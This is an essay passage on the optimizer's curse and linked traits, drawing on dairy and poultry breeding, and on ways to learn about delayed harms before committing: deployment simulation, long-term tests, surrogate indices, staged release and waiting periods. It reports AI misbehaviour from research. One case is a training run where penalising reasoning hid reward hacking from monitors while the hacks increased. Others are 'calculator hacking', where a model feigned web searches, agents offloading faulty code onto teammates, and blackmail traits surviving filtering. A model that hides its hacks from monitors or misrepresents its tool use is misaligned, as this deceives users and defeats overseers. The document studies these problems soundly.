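The candidate that looks best often disappoints even when S and L are unrelated, and people easily confuse this effect with that of a real relation between S and L. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who estimates the value of every option and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates may be unbiased, with each option's error averaging zero. But an option is more likely to be picked when its error is favourable, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

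With three equally good options, the winner falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options shrink the effect. When three options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had reported 0.22 because of a simulation error.

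Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the selector would expect of such an option before studying it. If the true values have variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², and both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a good test case, with ten labeled boxes of gold coins. One label reads 50 and is exact. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number of coins. Those labels run from 36 to 60, so the box marked 60 looks like the best choice.

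The difference between two such dice has a variance of 66.5. The nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, so differences in the real contents can account for only about 5 of it, and w is 5/71.5, or 0.07. The labels average 48.6, and the tempting box's label is 11.4 above that. Its corrected estimate is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50. All nine boxes actually held 45 coins.

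The correction changed the choice because the labels were not equally reliable. If they had been, it would have pulled every estimate towards the average by the same proportion and left the ranking unchanged. A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that in the usual case the optimizer expects too much but doesn't decide badly.

A *linked trait* is a trait that changes when someone selects for another, because the two tend to occur together among the candidates. This problem differs from the optimizer's curse, which comes from errors in measuring S. If these errors vary as much as S itself, the candidate that scores highest out of 100 appears to be worth 3.55 but is really worth 1.77. That is still far above average, and a wider search would raise the real value further. If S and L are negatively linked, the winner can disappoint even though the selector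 measured S perfectly.

Measuring S more accurately fixes the first problem but makes the second worse, because measurement error weakens the selection and so limits the late harm. With ρ at −0.3, the best of 100 has an expected late value of −2.13 if the selector measures S with errors that large, and −3.01 if the selector measures it exactly.

### Milk and fertility

Dairy farming has the longest record of a linked trait. From 1964 to 2004, American breeders selected Holstein cows for milk, and the average yield rose 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year. Fertility fell almost linearly over the same period, and *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that the cows of 2004 took about 30 days longer to conceive than those of 1964.

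Much else changed on farms in those 40 years, but the University of Minnesota had kept two groups of Holsteins under the same management, one selected for milk and the other left unselected as a control. The selected group followed the national trend in both milk and fertility, and the control group changed in neither.

Researchers still disagree about whether milk yield and fertility are genetically opposed. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* describes two explanations for the decline in fertility. Either genes for high yield reduce fertility, or fertility declined because nobody selected for it. In the population that study examined, the correlations between milk yield and fertility were small and could have been zero. The Minnesota herd is evidence against lack of selection as the only cause, because nobody selected its control group for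 fertility either, and that group's fertility held steady. But inbreeding, or something else that came with selection, could have contributed to the decline.

Breeders care about the *genetic correlation*, which is the correlation between the inherited parts of two traits, excluding the effects of feed and housing. *Genetic Insights*, a study of cows in subtropical regions after their first calving, found generally unfavourable genetic correlations between milk yield and fertility, and cites earlier work in which the link strengthened during lactation. The estimates range from clearly unfavourable to about zero, depending on the herd and on when the milk is measured.

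Comparing farms can even give a correlation of the opposite sign. The study with the near-zero correlations cites LeBlanc, who found better fertility in herds that gave more than 10,000 kg per lactation, largely because those farms fed their cows and managed breeding better. Good management raises both traits, so high-yielding herds can be more fertile even if the genes that raise yield lower fertility within each herd. A breeder who estimated ρ by comparing farms would conclude that selecting for milk was safe.

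Infertility could be observed, but it went unrecorded or counted for little, partly because it is awkward to measure. *Estimation of Genetic Parameters for Female Fertility Traits* mentions breeders who recorded only the last insemination and left out the failed ones. According to *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, Norway had included fertility in its breeding index since 1972, using the share of young females that did not need a second insemination within 56 days. Other countries took decades longer to include fertility in theirs.

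*New composite traits for joint improvement of milk and fertility trait* credits the newer indices with slowing the decline in fertility, but not with restoring it to its 1964 level. It also notes that breeders can find bulls that are good for both traits, because the correlation is well short of −1. Suppose two traits vary equally, matter equally and have a correlation of −0.3, and a breeder picks the best of 100 animals.

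| Breeder selects on | Change in milk | Change in fertility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk alone | +2.51 | −0.75 | 1.76 |
| Milk plus fertility | +1.48 | +1.48 | 2.97 |

A breeder can therefore still improve both traits when the link between them is unfavourable, but each improves more slowly. The link does damage mainly when the breeder scores only one trait.

The genetic correlation between traits can also change as breeders select. Falconer pointed out in 1960 that selecting on several traits at once should create negative genetic correlations between them. Genes that are good for both traits spread first, and once every animal has them, the remaining genetic differences come from genes that help one trait at the other's expense. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* simulated 50 generations of dairy breeding. Even when every gene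 was good for both milk and fertility, the correlation fell from about 0.65 to 0.34.

In the same simulations, selecting for milk alone raised fertility slightly, about an eighth as fast as selecting for fertility did. When the program selected genetic variants that helped milk and hurt fertility, fertility fell steadily. The effect of selecting for milk on fertility therefore depended on how the genes linked the two.

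### Hens that share a cage

A hen can have an excellent laying record because she harms the hens around her. Suppose hens live nine to a cage, and a domineering hen lays 20 more eggs a year than a placid one but pecks and crowds her eight cage mates so that each lays 5 fewer. The cage then produces 20 fewer eggs overall, but a breeder who ranks hens by their own eggs will keep her and her daughters. If harder selection fills a cage with nine such hens, each gains 20 eggs and loses 40, so each lays 20 fewer than a hen in an all-placid cage.

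Something similar seems to have happened in Dekalb XL, a commercial strain. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* recounts that over more than 20 years of selection, the strain's egg production rose significantly, while deaths from pecking and cannibalism among birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold.

In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment in which he selected whole cages of hens. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family according to how the group did. Muir (1996) reported the resulting changes in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*.

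| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Chance that a hen laid on a given day | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. If they had lived 348 days but kept laying at the old rate, each would have laid about 181 eggs. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the death rate in the shared cages had fallen to that of unselected hens kept one to a cage (9.1%). Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the birds' beaks.

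Those unselected hens show that the deaths in shared cages were not inevitable, but they are a weak control for the change over time. Muir kept them in single cages, so they don't show whether conditions in the shared cages also improved between generations 2 and 6. The fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8% is large enough that selection probably caused most of it. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* takes the rapid response as a sign that hens differ substantially in their inherited effect on cage mates.

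A more direct comparison comes from two lines of Japanese quail bred for weight at six weeks under restricted feeding. Researchers selected one line only for each bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and the other for that plus its effect on its companions. After 23 rounds, the first line was no heavier, and its mortality had risen by about 0.32 deaths per hatch with each round. The second line had gained about half a gram per hatch. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* attributes the first line's failure to gain weight to the two effects moving in opposite directions and cancelling out.

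*A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports cases with both signs, so this is not a general law about productive animals. Selecting poultry for early body weight reduced aggression in one study, and hens that turned feed into eggs efficiently were less aggressive in another. But selecting for more eggs and earlier laying made hens more dominant and aggressive. Even within one species, ρ depends on which measure of productivity the breeder picks.

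People already select AI agents by each agent's own actions, the method that went wrong with hens. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the examples of a training loop that carries forward the copies whose actions earned a reward and a customer who gives the next job to the copy that finished the last one. This method favours an agent that finishes sooner by leaving faulty code for its teammates to repair, and a developer would have to score the whole team to select against such an agent. It is unknown whether agents differ enough in this respect for it to matter.

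### A penalty on what a model writes

In October 2026 Google described an AI training run in which pressure on a visible trait was followed by more of a hidden one. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking and similar shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The model came to discuss shortcuts much less but did not take fewer of them.

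Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that happened without any mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

If we treat the 26% as an increase in the number of hacks, which is only roughly right, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to about 80. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

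Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that assigned rewards could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the additional hacks, since ordinary rewards for finished tasks could have caused them. The run was also small and not part of any model that Google released.

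This case involved training, not a person choosing among finished candidates. Training adjusts one model many times, and each adjustment favours whatever scored well. It can create a habit of silence, whereas a person who picks the least suspicious of ten finished models can get that habit only if one of the ten already has it. The result is therefore indirect evidence about selection by people, though it is relevant to the candidates they choose from. If developers train every candidate against a measure and then choose by the same measure, ρ among those candidates may be lower than before training.

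A study by a Google DeepMind team is closer to actual selection. Developers often train a new model to imitate an older model's answers, after removing the ones that look bad. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts left these traits in place, but having a different model write the answers removed them. The older model's answers evidently carry traits that a person reading them one by one doesn't see.

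### How much anyone knows about ρ for AI

This shows that ρ can be negative, but a sceptic can fairly reply that nobody knows its value for most traits of AI models. User approval accompanied flattery in GPT-4o, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claim that systems with greater cognitive capacity are harder to control. Neither case provides a measured correlation.

Some evidence suggests that ρ is positive. OpenAI found that training a model for traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility in realistic scenarios also improved its results on a broad range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this on one open model in *Beneficial Trait RL*, but got much weaker results on others. If good traits tend to occur together, a developer who selects for the visible ones will also get some hidden ones.

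An effect found in one model may be absent from another. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI on a test of whether reinforcement learning makes a model prioritize its grader's approval over the intended task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the test to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had found.

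Trends across releases don't settle the sign of the correlation either. Boudry cites evidence that successive models have scored better on alignment as they became more capable. But developers have put more work into both, as good dairy farmers do with yield and fertility, and that could explain the trend. The trend doesn't show what happens when a developer with a fixed amount of safety work picks the most capable of 100 versions.

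Suppose a selector doesn't know the sign of ρ, which is equally likely to be −0.3 or +0.3. In the earlier table, the best of 100 then has an expected full value halfway between −0.50 and 5.52, which is 2.51, the same as if ρ were zero. Not knowing the sign is therefore no reason to search less for someone who cares only about the average result. But the candidate's expected late value is either −3.01 or +3.01, depending on the sign, and this spread grows as the search widens, reaching 3.89 either way at 1,000 candidates. That matters a great deal if the late harm would be irreversible. Falconer's argument is another reason for caution. Developers who select for both ability and good behaviour will probably use up the changes that improve both first, so a link that is favourable today may weaken as they continue.

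Knowing ρ would remove most of the danger. A selector who knew it was −0.3 would stop choosing the highest scorer, because a high S would be evidence of a bad L. The loss in the first row of the table affects only selectors who don't know about the link. Cattle breeders could learn about the link in their herds from the records of very many cows. To have a good chance of telling a correlation of −0.3 from zero, a selector needs about 85 candidates whose late effects are known, and no AI company has released that many comparable models.

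Researchers can get far more data from inside a training run, where a model makes many thousands of attempts at its tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Such measurements could replace some of the guesswork about ρ, but only for traits that developers already know how to detect.

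## Learning more before the choice is final

A selector who doesn't know how early results relate to later ones can try to get some of the later evidence before committing. AI developers can replay real conversations with a new model, which mainly helps with consequences that depend on context. Companies can run a few experiments for months and use them to interpret shorter ones, which helps with delayed consequences. They can also release a candidate to a growing share of users, which helps with consequences that appear only at scale.

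### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its version of the first method "deployment simulation". As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developers sample recent conversations with a model already in use, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Automated graders also count how many replies show each known kind, and the developers use the counts to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. If the company releases the model, it checks the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations.

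For most safety tests, someone has to imagine a situation in which a model might misbehave and write a prompt for it. Here users have already supplied the situations, in roughly their real proportions. It is as if the company in the braking example could replay its customers' trips, on dry and icy roads, with the new brakes fitted.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. They left out business accounts, other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

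Replayed conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or a test.

| Transcripts | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Ordinary tests | 98.9% to 100% |

Cues such as exam-style questions made the ordinary tests easy to spot. GPT-5.2 also explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 27% of runs on one set of ordinary tests, but in fewer than 0.02% of real or replayed conversations. This is good evidence that replay reduces evaluation awareness, but it comes from one model, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

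### How accurate the forecasts were

A selector first wants to know whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where they showed no difference between any of the models. Only four of the 13 cases involved GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

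The 92% figure is also of limited use before release, when nobody knows which categories will change a lot. A selector needs to know how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. In the published (rounded) figures for forbidden content, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is still good, although some of those changes turned out to be small.

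The researchers also compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with a much simpler rule, which assumes that every kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. Deployment simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates had hardly changed, and in those categories the simulation's errors outweighed the information it added. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A selector would still have reason to run the simulation, because the simple rule can never predict a change.

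The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, which protects against adjusting the forecasts to fit. But OpenAI didn't have the improved forecasts when it chose to release the model, so the results were not quite a test of forecasting before release.

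### Calculator hacking

After releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI discovered a new kind of misbehaviour, which it calls calculator hacking. The model used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This form of reward hacking can mislead users, who may trust an answer more if they think the model looked it up.

Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before the actual release. The audit didn't require anyone to think of the behaviour first, which is an advantage over a list of test prompts. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so we can't infer much from this result about how often the audit would miss something rarer.

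The forecast of how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4 was poor. The table also includes emotional reliance, the category for replies that encourage a user to depend on the chatbot in a harmful way.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Previous model, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

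A selector who relied on the first forecast would have thought calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it had more than tripled. The forecast was off by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts. Errors as large as the first were unusual, but a selector doesn't know in advance which forecasts will have them.

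To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own period of use. Because these were the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how the simulation and the product generated replies, which they have since fixed.

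Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search or a command may give a different result a month later, and an untested model with access to live systems could do real damage. In a separate study of coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model one real ending and one simulated ending and asked it to pick the real one. At first the judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the team gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses.

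### Rare and slow harms in a replay

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 cases. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Developers can reach somewhat rarer behaviour with the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues or by replaying more conversations, but by the rule of three, simple counting would still take too many conversations to be practical for a catastrophe. Replaying conversations separately also can't detect harm that arises when many copies affect one another.

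The method provides even less information about delayed consequences. The replay ends after the candidate writes one reply. The user who wrote the original messages never sees that reply, so it can't comfort them, mislead them or make them more dependent on the chatbot. Replaying many more conversations would not help, since none would contain a user's reaction to the candidate's reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve forecasts of how often the model would misbehave, but those forecasts did not cover what would happen to people.

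Graders can count replies that seem likely to do slow harm, as they did for emotional reliance, but this count is a stand-in for the harm itself. It depends on someone already knowing which replies do harm, much as simulated hindsight in training depends on a simulator that can predict the consequences. Even the check after release covered only the period from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4 came out, so it could not have shown an effect that takes months.

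The conversations also come from people using an older model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will ask for things that hardly appear in the old conversations. Replay therefore handles context best when the new model is a modest improvement on the last one.

### Adverts that users learn to ignore

Measuring a slow effect on people requires real people and enough time. Google measured one such effect with adverts on its search pages. Showing more adverts usually brings more clicks at first, but if the adverts are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite ads sightedness.

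A three-month A/B test mixes this learning with the immediate effect of showing more adverts. By the end, one group sees more adverts than the other and has also had three months to get used to them. The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it changes with the season and with other updates to the site. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that the team found it basically impossible to correct for these changes statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

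Their first solution was to show both groups the same adverts after the three months. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had experienced before. This worked, but gave no results until the end. The second solution added a group that saw the new adverts for only one day. Each day the researchers drew this group afresh from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the old adverts. The example below uses invented numbers for a change that raises the number of adverts by 20%.

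| Group, on day 90 | Adverts shown | Share clicked | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old adverts throughout | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| New adverts for this day only | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| New adverts for 90 days | 120 | 8% | 9.6 |

A short test would show 20% more clicks, as in the second row, but after 90 days there are 4% fewer. The last two groups see the same adverts on the same day, so the difference between them measures only what people have learned. The researchers can repeat the comparison daily and watch the effect grow.

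Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that, across ten changes to Google's adverts, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at about the same speed each time. This is the favourable kind of delay described above, in which part of the effect appears early. Whether willingness rose or fell depended on how relevant the earlier adverts had been and how good the pages they linked to were. Google could then build a model that used immediately available measures of quality to predict the slow effect of many new changes. The model was less useful for changes to page design, and it was based on few data points because each took about three months to collect.

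In 2011 Google changed how it ranks adverts to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. A company that chose by short-term clicks would have kept the extra adverts.

### How often early and late results disagree

Short tests appear to mislead less often than Google's case might suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests on these platforms typically last between three days and three months. The experts largely agreed that a change that helps in a short test rarely does harm in the long run, at least on the measures that platforms use.

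There are exceptions. Facebook removed some quality controls from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, including one against clickbait. After one month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube ranked trashy or tabloid-style videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more after three months. Both changes affected the quality of what people saw, one of the areas where the experts expect reversals.

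An effect can also grow enough to change a decision, even if its direction stays the same. In an experiment on the music service Pandora, some effects of adverts were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on how many people visit daily. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a week-long test shows only about 15% of it.

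The workshop's conclusion is some evidence that selecting on early results usually improves later results, but mainly for measures such as visits and revenue. A platform could keep people coming back for years while making them less happy, and these experiments would not detect it. The experts also warn that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies tend to stop tests early when the results are obviously bad, so they know less about how bad changes develop.

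### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

A selector who can't run a long experiment on every candidate may be able to use old records to interpret a short one. Economists have developed a method for this, the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes help more children finish school. It has a new experiment with test scores but no graduation results yet, and old records that contain both. From the records, researchers calculate the expected outcome for a child with given scores and background:

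index = E[Y | S, X]

Here Y is the later outcome, S the early measures and X what the researchers knew about the child beforehand. They then calculate the index for every child in the experiment and compare the averages for small and ordinary classes. In the simplest case, each early measure gets a fixed weight. If small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the records associate each maths point with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate and each reading point with 0.3, the estimated effect is

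4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points

This requires a fair comparison between the two groups and two further assumptions. The key one, *surrogacy*, is that once you know a child's early scores and background, knowing which class they were in doesn't help you predict whether they will graduate. Surrogacy fails if small classes also help in a way the tests don't measure, such as by improving behaviour. It would also have failed for flecainide, which suppressed premature heartbeats but killed people in another way. The second assumption, *comparability*, is that the same scores predict the same outcome in the experiment as in the old records.

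Neither assumption can be tested with those two datasets, because nobody has yet observed the later outcome in the experiment. Using several measures makes surrogacy more believable. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases well among informative online adverts, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Including the time people spend on the seller's website would help to reveal that lack of interest.

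Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California whose participants researchers had followed for nine years. They hid the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. Their estimate from the first six quarters of data came close to the actual long-term effect on employment. A government could have had its answer about seven years sooner, but confirming this required the full nine years of data. They suggest building a library of such checks, so that researchers know which early measures have worked for which kinds of programme.

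Netflix tried a simple version that uses early readings of the same measure it wants to predict. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with day-63 results in 200 A/B tests. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the early predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results would have led Netflix to launch. Agreement can be high despite these misses when few changes work. If one change in ten is worth launching, rejecting every change would be right 90% of the time.

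The index can also stop predicting later outcomes once people try to raise it. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 the way it did in the old records.

For AI models, the main obstacle is the lack of old records. To predict how a chatbot will affect users' well-being after a year, a developer needs data on people who used something similar enough for the comparison to be plausible, and whose well-being a year later is already known. A surrogate index can therefore predict a slow effect early if that effect has been recorded before. It could not have predicted the cancers caused by DES, because no earlier record linked anything measured in a pregnancy to cancer in a daughter 20 years later.

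### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the selector gives the candidate to a small group, then to larger ones, and stops if something goes wrong. Real people use the candidate for their own purposes, so each stage can reveal effects that a simulation leaves out, and larger stages reveal rarer harms. The example below assumes that each person has one chance of being harmed and that a single case is enough to recognise the problem. The last column uses the rule of three.

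| Stage | New users | Length | Rarest immediate harm it would probably show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 week | About 1 in 300 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2 weeks | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 | 10 million | 4 weeks | About 1 in 3.3 million |

After seven weeks, the selector releases the candidate to everyone. If a harm takes at least six months to appear, none of the three stages will show it, and the first cases will come more than four months after the full release.

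The selector should keep watching the early groups after their stages end, because a slow harm can appear first in the people who started earliest. Suppose a harm takes five weeks to appear, which is longer than any single stage. If the selector watches each group only during its own stage, they will miss it. But by the time of the full release, the first two groups, 101,000 people in all, will have used the candidate for more than five weeks, so the selector can catch the harm if it affects more than about 1 in 33,000 of them. The 10 million people in the third group will not have used it long enough to show the harm. A harm that is both slow and rare is therefore much harder to catch than one that is only slow or only rare.

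Introducing something in stages can also reveal interaction harms if the people in each stage interact with one another, as a few hundred early walkers on the Millennium Bridge would have done. But if a company gives a new AI agent to a random 1% of its customers, each copy may deal almost entirely with older agents. To see how the new copies affect one another, the company would have to give them to a whole team or organisation at once.

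Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments include too many highly active users and may miss people who visit rarely. A selector who starts with enthusiastic volunteers has a similar problem, because they may be better at spotting mistakes than the people who come later.

The selector can also learn about slow effects by leaving some people on the old version after the full release, while most users get the new one immediately. Common problems such as loneliness or poor sleep would occur anyway, so without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the candidate has made them more common. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook keeps such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes, and how researchers used one to study the effect of adverts over nine years.

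### The 14-day wait

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so a fault in one model could affect its successor before anyone notices. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. He made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period for significantly more capable models, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

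Amodei presents the legal wait as a speed limit, meant to keep companies from reaching the point where AI builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding. The wait would also give people time to find faults in the model, if they test it or use it for other work in the meantime. Suppose half of a model's faults appear in the first month of use, half of the rest in the second, and so on. Then about 28% would appear within 14 days, 75% within 60 days, and 88% within 90 days. A fault that takes at least six months to appear would not show up in any of these periods.

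Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much the waits would slow AI down. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The median estimate is that if the leading companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delay would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. He supports the idea but would like a longer wait.

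Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Such a delay gives staff time to prepare better tests and safeguards, but it provides no direct evidence about the next model, which doesn't exist yet. Lifland's group estimates that this one will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

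### What waiting costs

While a selector waits, people go without a candidate that may be good. After Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, for example, children had to wait several years while researchers tested its replacements. Amodei gives a similar reason for not stopping AI development, which he expects to bring great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction.

Suppose a good candidate brings 10 units of benefit a month, but there is a 5% chance that the candidate is bad and a full release would do 1,000 units of harm. The selector first watches a small group for T months. If the candidate is bad, each month has a 50% chance of revealing it, provided earlier months haven't. Let F(T) be the chance that a bad candidate is found out within T months. On average, waiting avoids 5% × 1,000 × F(T) units of harm and gives up 95% × 10 units of benefit a month.

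| Wait | Harm avoided | Benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25.0 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 months | 37.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| 3 months | 43.8 | 28.5 | 15.3 |
| 4 months | 46.9 | 38.0 | 8.9 |

Two months is the best of these. If the harm instead takes at least a year to appear, a two-month wait loses 19 units and avoids none of the harm. Waiting more than a year loses at least 114 units to avoid at most 50, so the selector should either release the candidate at once or reject it, depending on whether its lasting benefits outweigh the expected harm. A wait shorter than the delay can still be useful for other reasons, such as finding harms that appear sooner, but it doesn't protect against this one.

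Long tests also take up more testing capacity. A company that runs 25,000 tests a year, as Booking.com does, has about 960 running at once if each lasts two weeks, but would have 50,000 if each lasted two years. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running a few long experiments to check the early measures, though they add that nothing fully replaces a long experiment.

Competition makes waiting riskier for a single company. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a company waits and its rivals don't, it loses customers, and a rival's model may expose the public to the same kind of harm anyway. A waiting period that applies to everyone largely avoids this, which is a good argument for making it law. Rivals abroad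 would remain, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to pause despite them. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

Much of this depends on the 1,000 units of harm, and that figure depends on how quickly the selector could withdraw the candidate. If a quick withdrawal would limit the harm to 100 units, waiting a month would avoid only 2.5 units on average and lose 9.5, so the selector would do better to release the candidate immediately and watch it closely. If withdrawal were impossible and the harm were 100,000 units, the selector should wait much longer, or refuse.

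## Undoing a choice after the harm is seen

A selector who can withdraw a candidate soon after it does harm has less need to foresee the harm. Premise 4 of the argument, that reversal comes too late or costs too much, is true of only some candidates. Whether it is true depends mainly on how long people take to act and how much harm continues afterward.

### How much harm builds up first

Someone has to notice the harm, work out that the candidate caused it, and take the candidate out of use. If the candidate does r units of harm a month until then, the total is

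H = r × (time to detect + time to attribute + time to reverse) + K

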